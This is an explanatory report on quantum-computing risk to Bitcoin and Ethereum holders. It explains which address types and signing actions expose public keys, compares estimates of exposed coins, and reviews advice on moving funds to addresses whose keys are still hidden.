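Suppose a person has half a bitcoin, worth $21,650, and moving it means a $5 fee and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the coins in the transfer (the fee and the chance are illustrative). Moving then costs about $27 on average, which is worthwhile only if the chance of theft exceeds roughly one in 800. On Cook's middle estimate, that chance is close to zero for now, because nobody will spend $100 million to steal $21,650. The curve would have to lose another 12 or 13 bits of strength before the theft became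 profitable, assuming the thief must pay separately for each key.

An exchange with 5,000 bitcoins behind one exposed key is in a different position. Those coins are worth more than $200 million, so stealing them would cover the cost of an attack at Cook's middle estimate. Professional staff who rehearse the transfer might cut the risk of error to one in 100,000. Moving the coins is then worthwhile if the chance of theft is above one in 100,000. It is hard to be sure that the chance is lower than that after two governments have confirmed a discovery in cryptography now in use.

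Most of the advice now follows this division. The venture capital firm a16z also sees no immediate, widespread threat. It asks holders with more than $10 million to limit the exposure of their public keys, organisations to plan their migration, and everyone else only to install routine updates, according to EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Crypto Users With More Than $10 Million to Limit Public-Key* (2026). Drake mentioned the same $10 million on 2 December, but EconoTimes reports a lower threshold of 50 bitcoins alongside it. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone whose coins all sit behind one exposed key.

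Smaller holders can reasonably wait, but they are then relying on a warning arriving before their funds are stolen. The December warning came from companies that wanted the problem fixed, and it did not include a method. A less scrupulous discoverer would give no warning. It is sensible for small holders to check now whether their public keys are exposed and to have a fresh address ready, so that moving funds later takes an hour rather than a weekend.

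## Which Bitcoin addresses reveal the public key

The first few characters of a Bitcoin address usually show whether its format hides the public key. Even if it does, the holder may have since revealed the key, for example by spending from the address.

Bitcoin's ledger records separate deposits, which programmers call outputs, rather than account balances. Each output has a locking script, a short set of conditions that a spender must meet. An address is a readable form of a locking script. Babbush and colleagues count seven standard types of script, which together hold nearly all bitcoin. The types differ in when they reveal the public key, but all seven rely on elliptic-curve signatures, so once the key is visible, none protects coins from an attacker who can break those signatures.

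| Output type | Address starts with | On the blockchain on receipt | Added on spending | Key hidden if never spent from or used elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-to-public-key (P2PK) | No address format | The public key | A signature | No |
| Bare multisig (P2MS) | No address format | All the public keys | The required signatures | No |
| P2PKH | 1 | A hash of the public key | The public key and a signature | Yes |
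| P2SH | 3 | A hash of a script | The script, any keys in it, and signatures | Yes |
| P2WPKH | bc1q (42 characters) | A hash of the public key | The public key and a signature | Yes |
| P2WSH | bc1q (62 characters) | A hash of a script | The script, any keys in it, and signatures | Yes |
| Taproot (P2TR) | bc1p | A public key | Usually just a signature | No |

### Keys in plain view

Pay-to-public-key is the oldest type, and miners received their rewards this way in Bitcoin's first years. The locking script puts the public key itself on the ledger, so the owner adds only a signature to spend the coins. Satoshi's coins are of this type.

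Many block explorers hash the key of a P2PK output and display the result as an address starting with 1, which makes the output look safer than it is. Even specialists can mistake such an output for the hashed type, P2PKH. *BIP 360* (Beast, Heilman and Duke, 2024), a draft proposal for a new output type, uses 1A1zP1eP5QGefi2DMPTfTL5SLmv7DivfNa as its example of a P2PKH address, but the public key behind that address has been public since January 2009 because it is in Bitcoin's first block. Admirers of Satoshi have sent coins to the address for years, and all of those coins were exposed on arrival.

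Bare multisig is for coins that need several signatures to spend, such as any two out of three. In that case, the locking script lists all three public keys, and a thief would have to recover two private keys instead of one. At Drake's rate of a week per key, this would take one GPU cluster two weeks. The second key only delays the theft, because the thief can start at any time.

Both types are now very rare in everyday use. Stütz, Stifter and colleagues (2026) found in *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* that together they account for less than 0.25% of Bitcoin transactions up to April 2025. But P2PK outputs still hold a little over 1.7 million bitcoins, nearly 9% of the total, because many of the early mining rewards have never moved.

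### Keys behind a hash

P2PKH, short for pay-to-public-key-hash, is the classic format of Maya's and Tom's addresses. P2WPKH is its equivalent in the format Bitcoin introduced in 2017 with an upgrade called Segregated Witness, or SegWit. The upgrade moved signatures and keys into a separate part of the transaction to save space. They are still public there, so spending from a bc1q address exposes the key just as spending from an older address does. According to Babbush and colleagues, P2WPKH is now the most popular type.

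P2SH and P2WSH addresses contain the hash of a script instead of the hash of a single key. The script can set almost any condition for spending, but a common one requires signatures from two of three keys. Nobody else can see the script until the owners spend. They must then publish all of it, including all three public keys, so that other computers can check it against the hash.

Suppose a company signs payments with two keys in its offices and keeps a third in a bank vault as a backup. Its first payment reveals all three public keys, including the one for the vault key, which has signed nothing. If the company also uses the vault key alone to protect a separate reserve, that reserve's public key is no longer hidden. The company would not suspect this from the reserve's address, because that address has never sent a payment.

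An address starting with 3 may have only one signer. For some years, wallets also used this format to wrap an ordinary single-key SegWit address so that older software could pay it. The public key stays hidden until the first spend in that case too.

### Why the newest type shows its key

Taproot, which Bitcoin activated in November 2021, puts a public key on the ledger with the first deposit. This was a deliberate choice, but Babbush and colleagues call it a "security regression" because it brings back the weakness of the oldest address type.

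The key in a Taproot output is a combination of two things. The owner starts with an ordinary public key P, known as the internal key. The wallet then hashes P together with any alternative spending conditions to get a number t, and publishes

Q = P + t × G,

where G is the fixed starting point on the curve. Someone who knows the private key for P can add t to it and get the private key for Q. The owner can therefore spend with a single signature that matches Q, or else reveal one of the alternative conditions and satisfy it. Most owners just sign, and an observer can't tell whether there were any alternatives. This is good for privacy, and it lets elaborate arrangements look like simple payments.

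The designers could have published a hash of Q instead, but the network needs Q itself to check the signature, so the spender would have had to supply it later. For security, they wanted a 32-byte hash, which is as long as the key, so hashing would have saved no space when coins were received and added 32 bytes to each spend. They thought it offered little protection, since every key becomes visible when its owner spends and the keys to much of the supply were already exposed.

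That reasoning works well for an attack that takes minutes, but poorly for the one Drake describes, which takes a week to break a key and so threatens only keys that stay visible.

Some developers objected to Taproot before it took effect. In March 2021 Luke Dashjr, a long-standing Bitcoin developer, warned that it gave up an important protection against quantum computers. He argued that if most keys were hidden, the network could "pause" after quantum computers broke its cryptography and resume once developers had built a safe replacement, but that it might be unable to recover if the keys were exposed. He added that the features developers wanted from visible keys would also work with hashed ones, though they would require more computing and more traffic between the parties.

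Andrew Poelstra, another developer, replied in the same mailing-list thread, *PSA*, that hashing protected hardly anyone. Opponents of the warning had cited an estimate that 37% of the supply was exposed. Poelstra thought the figure was close to 100%, because wallets do not treat extended public keys as secrets and an attacker could easily obtain them. He also argued that Taproot outputs resist quantum computers better than older types, since the output key Q already contains a hash of the internal key.

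Under today's rules, a thief who recovers the private key for Q can take the coins, because a signature that matches Q is enough. Poelstra is right that the thief still wouldn't know P, but that secret would help only if Bitcoin first changed its rules to reject such signatures and let owners prove their claim another way. His point about extended public keys is stronger. A hashed address is still worth having, though, because a thief can download the ledger for free but would have to steal or buy each holder's extended public key separately.

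In bunker mode, a Taproot address never counts as fresh, because receiving bitcoin at a bc1p address exposes the public key before the owner has spent anything. A holder who moves savings from a reused address to a new bc1p address pays the network fee and still has an exposed key. *Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (Jones, 2026) quotes Glassnode as saying of reused addresses that "moving those coins to a fresh address ends this exposure". This is true only if the new address is a hashed type.

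This mistake is easy to make because Taproot is common, accounting for nearly 22% of Bitcoin transactions in 2025, according to Babbush and colleagues. Many wallets can create more than one type of address, so a holder should check the first four characters of the receiving address rather than rely on the wallet's brand. *BIP 360* would offer Taproot's main features without exposing the public key, using addresses that start with bc1z, but Bitcoin has not adopted it.

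*Quantum Disruption* (2025) warns that the growing use of Taproot, partly for tokens and collectibles, keeps increasing the number of exposed keys. The number of exposed coins has grown much less so far. In May 2026, Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* found 1.92 million bitcoins in output types that reveal the public key by design. P2PK outputs hold about 1.7 million of those, which leaves only around 200,000 for Taproot and bare multisig together, so most of the money that passes through Taproot evidently doesn't stay there.

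### One payment is enough

Every hashed address, like Tom's, loses its protection when the first payment from it reveals the public key. Babbush and colleagues compare the record of old transactions to a "cheat-sheet" for finding the public key behind a hash.

This causes trouble because Bitcoin keeps deposits separate even when they share an address. Suppose a freelancer has received deposits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bitcoins at a bc1q address. She has never spent from it, so the public key for all 1 bitcoin is still hidden. She then pays a bill of 0.1 bitcoin, and her wallet uses only the 0.5 deposit.

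Bitcoin transactions can't use part of a deposit. The payment therefore consumes the whole 0.5, sends 0.1 to the supplier, and returns 0.4 to the freelancer as change (leaving out the network fee). The signature exposes the key of her old address, where the deposits of 0.3 and 0.2 are still sitting. Where the change goes, and whether the wallet spends the other deposits too, decides how much she has at risk:

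| What the wallet does | Bitcoin behind the exposed key | Bitcoin behind a hidden key |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the 0.5 deposit and returns the change to the same address | 0.9 | 0 |
| Spends the 0.5 deposit and sends the change to a fresh address | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Spends all three deposits and sends the change to a fresh address | 0 | 0.9 |

Sending change to a new address is standard advice, but it doesn't protect deposits left at the old address, whose public key the payment has revealed. Wallets commonly select just enough deposits to cover a payment, so a holder who follows the advice can still have, for example, half a bitcoin at the old address.

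Spending all three deposits at once avoids the problem, though it costs a little more in fees because each extra deposit takes up space in the block. The payment and the sweep that Drake asks for become a single transaction, leaving no interval in which a thief could find money at the old address. The freelancer must still tell her clients to stop using that address. If one of them later pays an old invoice, the money will go to an address whose public key is already exposed.

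People also define "address reuse" differently. For privacy, receiving two payments at the same address already counts, because it shows that they belong to the same person. Receiving doesn't reveal the public key, so the freelancer's key stayed hidden through all three deposits until she spent one of them. presidiobtc's *Bitcoin's Quantum Readiness*, a report published on the code-sharing site GitHub, defines reuse as spending from an address more than once. That definition is too lenient, because a single spend exposes whatever is left at the address.

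Checking one address can also miss key reuse. The same public key can produce both a P2PKH address starting with 1 and a P2WPKH address starting with bc1q. If the owner spends from one, anybody can compute the other from the visible key and look up its balance.

The public key can also leak on another blockchain. Bitcoin, Ethereum and several smaller cryptocurrencies use the same curve, so one private key can control funds on all of them. Stütz and colleagues compared the visible public keys of six cryptocurrencies and found about 1.6 million that appeared on at least two, including 497,178 shared by Bitcoin and Ethereum. Blockchains that split from Bitcoin cause the same problem. Bitcoin Cash, for example, split off in 2017 and gave every Bitcoin holder an equal number of new coins controlled by the same keys. Someone who sold those coins and left their bitcoins untouched has revealed the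 public key to both, although the Bitcoin ledger shows no payment from them.

### How much bitcoin is exposed

Stütz and colleagues extracted nearly 1.5 billion different public keys from Bitcoin's ledger. Most of these keys are of no interest to a thief because their addresses are empty, so the number of coins still held at addresses with visible keys matters more than the number of keys.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that about 6.9 million bitcoins have exposed public keys. They counted everything in P2PK, bare multisig and Taproot outputs. For hashed address types, they counted the balance of any address that had ever sent a payment. They assumed that a published script always lets a successful attacker take the coins, which they admit may be wrong in a small number of cases.

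Glassnode put the number of coins with exposed public keys at 6.04 million in May 2026, or 30.2% of the supply. Of these, 1.92 million were exposed by design and 4.12 million because of how owners manage their addresses. Jones reports that Glassnode's total had risen to 7.12 million, or 35.4%, by 10 November. Those coins were worth about $308 billion at the 5 December price.

The research firm Bernstein published an estimate of about 6 million bitcoin on 3 December. According to EconoTimes' *Bernstein Estimates 6 Million Bitcoin Could Face Future Quantum Risk* (2026), the estimate is roughly 30% of the supply and describes the position in May, so it was half a year old when it was published. Glassnode's count from May is almost identical, so Bernstein may well be repeating it.

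| Count | Date of the count | Exposed bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis cited by presidiobtc | June 2025 | About 6.5 million |
| Babbush and colleagues | Spring 2026 | About 6.9 million |
| Glassnode | May 2026 | 6.04 million |
| Bernstein | May 2026 | About 6 million |
| Glassnode | November 2026 | 7.12 million |

Gershteyn and Alber (2026) compare several of these counts in *Quantum Horizon* and are reassured that the recent ones agree to within about five percentage points of the supply, though that is still a difference of about a million bitcoins.

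The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times, and exposure changes whenever a large holder reorganises its addresses. That explains why Bernstein's figure is so far below Glassnode's latest one. But Babbush and colleagues found nearly 900,000 more exposed bitcoins than Glassnode did at about the same time. Taproot can't be the reason, since both include it. If the two agree on the coins that are exposed by design, as they roughly seem to, the gap must lie in reused addresses, where Babbush and colleagues would have about 5 million bitcoins to Glassnode's 4.12 million. Babbush and colleagues' broad treatment of published scripts might account for a little of that gap, but the published methods don't explain the rest.

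All of these counts cover only what the Bitcoin ledger shows, so they leave out keys that owners have revealed on other blockchains or by giving an app an extended public key. A count by address can also miss a key that became visible through a different type of address. The true number is therefore likely to be higher than a careful count of the ledger, although Poelstra's "close to 100%" is a worst case in which the attacker has everybody's extended public keys.

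### Coins that nobody may be able to move

An exposed coin can be protected as long as it still has an owner with the private key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million of the vulnerable bitcoins are dormant, or have not moved for a long time. This figure overlaps with the 1.7 million bitcoins in P2PK outputs, but it counts coins by how long they have gone unmoved rather than by how they are stored.

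Daodu (2026) writes in *Which Bitcoin Wallets Are at Risk From Quantum Computers?* that the private keys to the 1.7 million bitcoin in P2PK outputs no longer exist. Gershteyn and Alber disagree and think that the owners of many P2PK coins, apart from Satoshi's, may still control them. Recent movements of very old coins support their view. *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (EconoTimes, 2026) linked to a report that at least 2,350 bitcoin from before 2011 had moved from outputs with visible public keys to outputs that show only a hash, so some sixteen-year-old keys probably still work.

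Gershteyn and Alber also draw a similarly unsupported conclusion. They call the 2.3 million dormant coins "irreducibly at risk" and say that their owners can never move them. But the ledger doesn't show whether the owner of a coin that has been still for sixteen years is dead, in prison or choosing to wait. The 2.3 million is better understood as an upper limit on how many of the dormant coins are lost than as a count of lost coins.

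They then subtract the 2.3 million dormant bitcoins from a total of about 6 million and conclude that owners could move the other 3.7 million to safety. The total matches Glassnode's May count, but the dormant figure comes from Babbush and colleagues, whose own total would leave 4.6 million. Glassnode's November total would leave 4.8 million. With any of these totals, most exposed bitcoins probably belong to someone who could protect them with an ordinary transfer.

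### A small number of large holders

The exposed bitcoins are very concentrated. Babbush and colleagues found that the 100,000 richest exposed addresses hold about 6.7 million of the 6.9 million exposed bitcoins. Roughly 6,000 of these addresses hold more than 50 bitcoins, the amount in a typical address in "Satoshi's shield".

Many of the richest addresses belong to exchanges. In May, about half of the bitcoins that Glassnode could attribute to exchanges were exposed, compared with less than 30% of everyone else's. Exchanges reuse addresses because it is convenient. Business partners often approve a destination address in advance, so an exchange that keeps changing its address must get each new one approved. Using a few stable addresses also makes it easier to prove to customers that the reserves exist, and can reduce fees.

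Exposure is avoidable despite these reasons. Glassnode found that 85% of Binance's labelled bitcoins and all of Bitfinex's were behind visible keys, but only 5% of Coinbase's. Outside the exchanges, all of Robinhood's coins were exposed, compared with about 2% of those held by the asset manager Fidelity. The governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and El Salvador had no exposed coins. Governments have an easier task because they rarely pay anything out, but Coinbase serves millions of customers and still keeps the public keys hidden for nearly all of its coins.

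The share of exchanges' bitcoins behind hidden keys fell from about 55% in 2018 to about 45% in May 2026. Since then, exposed coins at exchanges have risen from a little over 8% of the whole supply to 11.6%, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase in Glassnode's total of exposed coins. Coins exposed by design stayed at 9.6% of the supply, so the rest of the increase also came from reused addresses.

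Some of the change at exchanges may come from relabelled addresses. EconoTimes' *Monthly Bitcoin Measure Tracks Supply With Visible Public Keys* (2026) notes that the categories in one such measure can shift when analysts revise their view of which addresses belong together. But relabelling doesn't make a hidden key visible, so it is a poor explanation for the rise in the total. Custodians may have been planning a migration when Glassnode took its November reading, almost five weeks after Drake's post, but the ledger did not yet show one.

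## Which Ethereum accounts reveal the public key

An Ethereum address is 0x followed by 40 characters, whether or not its public key is exposed. A holder therefore can't tell from the first few characters, as they can with many Bitcoin addresses. Exposure depends on what the owner has signed with the private key, including on other networks and on websites.

Most people have an ordinary account, or externally owned account, which they control with a private key. The other kind, a contract account, is controlled by code. An ordinary account's address is the last 20 bytes of the Keccak-256 hash of its public key, written as 40 characters after the 0x.

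### How a signature gives the key away

An Ethereum transaction contains neither the public key nor the sender's address. The network's computers work out both from the signature, which saves space.

To sign, the wallet picks a secret random number u, a new one each time, and computes the point R = u × G. The first coordinate of R is a number r. The wallet then combines u and r with the private key k and with z, a hash of the text it is signing:

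s = (z + r × k) / u.

The signature consists of r, s and a small extra value that shows which of the two points with first coordinate r is the right one. Multiplying the equation by u and then by G, and writing K for the public key k × G, gives

K = (s × R − z × G) / r.

Everything on the right-hand side is public, so anyone can compute K. The private key no longer appears in the equation and remains as hard to find as before.

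The toy curve on which the private key 4 has the public key (12, 1) gives a small example. The multiples of G repeat every nine steps, so calculations with r, s and z use remainders after division by 9. Let z = 3 and u = 2. Then R is (2, 10), r is 2, and s is (3 + 2 × 4) / 2, or 11 / 2. Since 11 leaves a remainder of 2, s is 2 / 2, or 1. An observer who knows z, R and the signature computes 1 × (2, 10) − 3 × (1, 5), which is (1, 12), and divides it by r, which is 2. The result is the multiple of G that gives (1, 12) when doubled, which is the public key (12, 1).

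Programmers call this procedure ecrecover. According to *Signing*, a documentation page for the JavaScript library ethers, ecrecover needs only a message's hash and the signature, so it works on any signed text, not just transactions.

### One address for years

Bitcoin wallets routinely create new addresses and send change to them, whereas an Ethereum account works more like a bank account. If Maya has 10 ether in an account and pays somebody 1, the payment exposes the account's public key. The other 9 ether stay in that account, and her next deposit will probably go there too.

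An address often holds more than ether. Tokens, such as dollar-linked coins, are recorded in separate contracts, which track how much each address owns. Maya may also have open loans at a lending service, permissions she has granted to apps, votes in an organisation that runs on Ethereum, and a readable name such as maya.eth that friends use to pay her. Moving ether takes one transfer, but each token usually needs its own, and a voting history can't be moved at all. Babbush and colleagues give such ties as reasons people keep an account for a long time. An owner also can't change the key and keep the account, because the address is a hash of that key.

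The paper, which Drake co-wrote, concludes that this exposure "cannot be mitigated by user behavior" without a network-wide upgrade. Six months later, he was asking users to change their behavior. The two positions are compatible if the paper means accounts that people want to keep using, since they can't do so without revealing the key. But Maya can leave her busy account as it is and keep most of her money in a second account that she never uses to sign anything.

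Ethereum's developers plan to let individual accounts switch to a post-quantum signature without waiting for the whole network, under a proposal called EIP-8141 that ethereum.org describes on its page about quantum resistance. Until something like it takes effect, an owner who wants a hidden key has to move to a new address.

An Ethereum account in everyday use exposes its public key permanently, starting with its first transaction. *Quantum Disruption* says the key is exposed only between the broadcast of a transaction and its confirmation. That fairly describes the danger if the owner empties the account in one transaction and never uses it again, as bunker mode requires.

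### What exposes an ordinary account

| What the owner has done with the key | Public key exposed? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Only received payments | No | Nobody else |
| Sent one transaction | Yes | Everyone |
| Sent a transaction on another Ethereum-compatible network | Yes, on all of them | Everyone |
| Signed a login message | Yes | The website, and anyone who gets its records |
| Signed a token permit or a marketplace order | Yes | The app or marketplace at first, and everyone once the signature is on the blockchain |
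| Delegated the account to code under EIP-7702 | Yes | Everyone |
| Approved a payment from a shared contract wallet | Yes | Everyone |

An account can collect ether, tokens and unwanted promotional coins for ten years and still show the world only a hash.

Any outgoing transaction ends this, even one that moves no ether. Giving an app permission to spend a token, casting a vote on the blockchain and cancelling an earlier transaction all require a signature. A transaction that fails also exposes the key if a block includes it, which is the usual outcome when a contract rejects a request. An owner who remembers "never sending any money" from an account may still have exposed it. (The account's nonce, which counts these transactions, is a better guide than memory.)

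#### The same key on other networks

Many other blockchains copied Ethereum's account design so that they could run the same software. Avalanche's *Accounts, Keys, and Addresses*, for example, describes the same method of hashing the public key with Keccak-256 and taking the last 20 bytes as the address. Layer-2 networks such as Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, which process transactions more cheaply and record them in batches on Ethereum, also use this method. A wallet like MetaMask shows one address for all of these networks and lets the user switch between them.

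This is convenient, but a transaction on any one of them exposes the key on all of them. Suppose Maya keeps 50 ether in an account that has never sent anything on Ethereum, but she once used it to buy a $3 collectible on Base. The account looks untouched on Ethereum's ledger, but the purchase put her public key on Base's ledger, and the same key protects the 50 ether.

Signing a transaction on a test network, where developers try out software with worthless coins, also reveals the account's public key. Badretdinov explains in a programming tutorial that an address is identical on Ethereum's main and test networks, and that the user chooses the network only when signing. A developer who signs test transactions with the key to real savings therefore reveals the public key of the account that holds them.

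#### Signed messages

Many Ethereum users sign messages as well as transactions. Signing a message is free and leaves no record in the account's history, so it is easy to forget. But anyone who has the text and the signature can compute the public key. *Ethereum accounts* presents this as a useful feature because it proves who wrote the message. Project Eleven warns that public signatures made off the blockchain reveal a key just as transactions do. How many people can read the key depends on the kind of message.

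When a visitor logs in to a website with a wallet, the wallet signs a short text and sends the signature to the site. The site's operator can compute the visitor's public key from the signature, and so can anyone who later steals or buys the site's records. The login does not put the public key on the blockchain, so a thief would need those records before trying to derive the private key. A single login is therefore much less risky than a transaction, but the address is no longer fresh afterward, so an account holding large savings should not be used to log in to anything.

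Token permits are more serious. A permit is a signed message that lets an app move a certain amount of the owner's tokens. The app, or someone working for it, can submit the permit to the token's contract and pay the fee. The owner's signature is then permanently recorded on the blockchain in someone else's transaction, even though the owner's account may appear never to have sent anything.

Marketplace orders fall between the two. A seller signs an offer, such as a digital artwork for 2 ether, and the marketplace holds the offer until a buyer accepts. The buyer's transaction then publishes the seller's signature. If the marketplace shares its open offers with other sites, the signature may be public even if nobody buys.

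#### Delegating to code

Since 2025, a change to Ethereum called EIP-7702 has let ordinary accounts use a contract's code. The owner signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the network records the contract's address in the account. The account can then, for example, combine several actions into one or let somebody else pay the fees. MetaMask offers this as a "smart account".

The feature provides weaker protection than its name suggests. The authorisation is a signature recorded on the blockchain, so delegating exposes the public key even if another account submits the authorisation and pays the fee. Cancelling the delegation does not hide the public key again. *Quantum Disruption* points out that the original private key still has full control of the account. If the borrowed code requires a second approval for large payments, anyone with the private key can bypass it by sending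 an ordinary transaction.

#### Hardware wallets and several accounts

A Ledger or Trezor device protects only the private key, so a hardware wallet account that sends one transaction a year exposes its public key just as a busy MetaMask account does.

These wallets do make it easy to open another account from the same seed phrase, and Project Eleven confirms that exposing one account's key does not by itself endanger the rest. If an extended public key leaks, however, the arrangement of the accounts matters. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how MetaMask and Ledger Live arrange them. MetaMask puts all its accounts in one branch of the wallet, so that branch's extended public key reveals the public keys of all of them, including those the owner has not used yet. Ledger Live gives each account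 its own branch, so one account's extended public key does not reveal the next account's public key.

### Contract wallets and their owners

A contract account has no private key, so it has no public key to expose. Its address comes from a hash of its creator's address and other details of its creation. Its code determines who can spend, and in most contract wallets the code checks signatures from ordinary accounts, so the security of these wallets depends on their owners' keys.

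Safe is a popular contract wallet for companies and other groups that want several people to approve each payment. For example, a Safe might have three owners and require any two of them to approve a payment. The contract stores the owners' addresses, which are hashes. When two owners approve a payment, their signatures go onto the blockchain and reveal their public keys. The third owner's key stays hidden, whereas a Bitcoin wallet with the same rule has to publish all three keys the first time it makes a payment.

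That is less of an advantage than it seems, because the first payment from a Safe of this kind always exposes two keys, and a thief would need only two to approve another payment. A Safe can even be this exposed before it has paid anything, if two of its owners joined with the MetaMask accounts they use every day. Looking up only the Safe's own address would not reveal the problem.

Unlike the holder of an ordinary account, a Safe's owners can vote to replace an owner's address with a new one. This returns control to owners whose public keys are hidden, while the money, tokens and permissions stay where they are. For an organisation with hundreds of approved counterparties, this is much easier than announcing a new address. The vote exposes the public keys of those who sign it, so enough of the new owners must have keys that have never signed anything.

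Other contract wallets set their own rules for what counts as a valid signature. The ERC-4337 standard has made these wallets easier to use since 2023. Such a wallet could in principle require a post-quantum signature, but Babbush and colleagues note that Ethereum has no built-in support for checking one, and doing so in ordinary contract code is expensive. They add that every action on Ethereum still has to begin with an ordinary account.

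Many contracts hold money for thousands of people and give special powers to an administrator, who may be able to replace the code or withdraw funds. Among the 500 contracts with the most ether, Babbush and colleagues found at least 70 that appeared to have an administrator, holding about 2.5 million ether in total. They counted a contract if its public log contained a change of administrator, an upgrade or a transfer of ownership. This is a rough test, since an owner who permanently gives up control leaves the same kind of entry. In USDC, a dollar-linked token, Project Eleven found administrative roles held by single accounts, or groups of accounts, whose public keys were already exposed.

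### Staked ether

To stake ether, holders lock it up as a deposit and run a validator, a program that votes on which blocks the network should accept. Validators sign with separate keys, using a scheme called BLS that lets the network merge thousands of signatures into one. BLS uses a different elliptic curve, BLS12-381, from ordinary accounts. A validator's public key appears in the deposit transaction and in the network's register of validators, so no form of bunker mode can hide it. Replacing the key means withdrawing the stake and depositing it again, which is slow.

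The network pays out a validator's stake only to its withdrawal address, which is usually an ordinary account or a contract. That address matters more to the owner's savings than the signing key does. Somebody who computed the signing key could make the validator break the rules and lose part of its stake, but could not collect the money. If the withdrawal address is an ordinary account that has never signed anything, it can receive payouts for years with its public key still hidden.

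Most stakers have not taken advantage of this. On 3 November 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 814,177 validators with 44.2 million ether, and 61% of that stake would return to ordinary accounts whose keys were exposed. An owner cannot fix this by editing the withdrawal address. The usual remedy is to stop the validator, wait for the stake to arrive at the exposed account, and then move it to one whose key is hidden.

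Some early validators have no withdrawal account yet. Their record contains only the hash of a second BLS public key. To name an account, the owner must sign with the matching private key, which reveals the public key. The choice is permanent, so it makes sense to name a new account that the owner will use for nothing else.

### How much ether is exposed

In their April 2026 paper, Babbush and colleagues used a public copy of the Ethereum ledger in Google's BigQuery database to find the 1,000 accounts with the most ether and check which had sent a transaction. The accounts that had sent one held about 20.5 million ether, or around 17% of the supply. This is a minimum, because it excludes every account outside the top 1,000.

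In June, Gershteyn and Alber put the total at between 50% and 65% of all ether, most likely 55% to 60%. They subtracted staked ether and ether in contracts from the whole supply, and assumed that nearly all the rest was in accounts that had already revealed their keys. The best available count was from 2021, when the consulting firm Deloitte added up the balances of all addresses that had ever sent a transaction and got more than 65%. Gershteyn and Alber called a direct recount the "one outstanding data task".

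Jin and colleagues have since done that recount, examining 345 million addresses on 4 November. Of the 76.7 million ether that was not staked, ordinary accounts that had sent a transaction held 54.6%, ordinary accounts that had never sent one held 33.3%, and contracts held 12.0%.

The exposed accounts hold 41.9 million ether, or 35% of the total of about 120.9 million, which includes staked ether. The 54.6% is a share of a smaller total that excludes staked ether, so it does not confirm the June estimate, although it appears to.

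| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Exposed ether | Share of all ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, cited by Gershteyn and Alber | 2021 | All addresses that had sent | Not given | Over 65% |
| Babbush and colleagues | April 2026 | Senders among the 1,000 largest accounts | 20.5 million | 17% |
| Gershteyn and Alber | June 2026 | All accounts, by subtraction | 61–79 million | 50–65% |
| Jin and colleagues | November 2026 | All ordinary accounts that had sent | 41.9 million | 35% |
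| The same, plus stake that would return to such accounts | November 2026 | As above, with 27 million staked ether | 68.8 million | 57% |

Gershteyn and Alber wrongly assumed that nearly all accounts had revealed their keys. In the November count, 38% of the ether in ordinary accounts belonged to accounts that had never sent anything. Their range fits only if it includes staked ether that would return to an exposed account, but they deliberately excluded that ether.

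The 35% is almost the same as the share of bitcoins that Glassnode found exposed six days later. This is surprising because Ethereum's design, unlike Bitcoin's, encourages people to keep one address. Ethereum's reputation for much greater exposure seems to come partly from old figures, though it is accurate if staked ether is included.

The true number is higher than 35%, because Jin and colleagues did not count keys exposed only through permits or EIP-7702 authorisations. They also used data only from Ethereum's main network, so they would count an account like Maya's, which has sent transactions only on Base, as unexposed. Nobody has measured how many exposed keys these two omissions leave out.

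Exchanges and other custodians hold a large part of the exposed ether. Jin and colleagues linked 11.19 million ether to 357 such firms. Of this, 10.01 million was in just 1,869 ordinary accounts. Exposed keys controlled 97% of that amount, nearly a quarter of all the exposed ether they found. The industry keeps only about half of its bitcoins behind exposed keys. Robinhood had 1.24 million ether and only ten ordinary accounts with a non-negligible balance.

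Several of these firms, including Robinhood, use multi-party computation, in which multiple machines each hold a share of the private key and sign together. This protects well against a hacker who gets into one machine. But the result is still an ordinary signature, which reveals the account's public key. After a break in the cryptography, a thief could compute the complete private key from the public key without collecting any of the shares.

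Ethereum has one clear advantage over Bitcoin because very little of its exposed money seems to be abandoned. Gershteyn and Alber cite an estimate by the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team that about 0.1% of the ether supply is both exposed and abandoned. Dormant coins with exposed keys make up about 12% of Bitcoin's supply. Nearly all exposed ether therefore probably has an owner who could still move it.

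Smaller holders are less exposed than the exchanges, and the exposed share falls as their balances grow. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that about 78% of ordinary accounts with at least 0.01 ether are exposed, compared with 62% of those with at least 0.1. One likely reason is that some people already keep their savings in one account and spend from another. These figures count only ether. Another 1.33 million accounts hold less than 0.1 ether but at least $100 in one of three dollar-linked tokens, which the same key protects.

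## Checking whether your own key is exposed

Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a blockchain shows the public key behind an address. Checking whether the key has leaked another way takes longer and may depend on what the owner remembers about an old tax return or exchange form.

Only people who hold their own keys can do this check themselves. Customers of an exchange don't choose the addresses that hold their coins, according to CryptoHow's *Bunker mode* (2026), a Dutch guide published two days after Drake's post.

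### What the guides told holders to look for

The guides agree that sending a payment from an address permanently reveals its public key, but they disagree about addresses that have only received money.

CryptoHow's only test is whether the address has ever sent anything. If it hasn't, according to the guide, the blockchain contains only a fingerprint of the key. Wise uses the same test. It works for ordinary Ethereum accounts and most Bitcoin addresses, but it fails for Taproot addresses (those starting with bc1p), which expose the key as soon as they receive money. A reader who had only received money at a Taproot address would wrongly conclude that the key was hidden.

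Wise also applies the test to whole wallets, recommending ones that have never signed a transaction. But a Bitcoin wallet can contain hundreds of addresses, some used and some not, so the result often differs between addresses in the same wallet. CryptoHow avoids this mistake by telling readers they don't need a new wallet.

The better instructions predate Drake's warning. Daodu published a guide on the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. on 12 September 2026, 25 days before Drake's post, with quantum computers in mind. He tells holders to check the type of address and whether anyone has spent from it. He says Taproot addresses are exposed from the start, and so are coins sent to an address after it has been spent from. Geudens (2026), in *How EU crypto regulation helps AI-era hackers steal Bitcoin*, also correctly describes Taproot as exposed from the start, and he covers leaks that never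 reach a blockchain.

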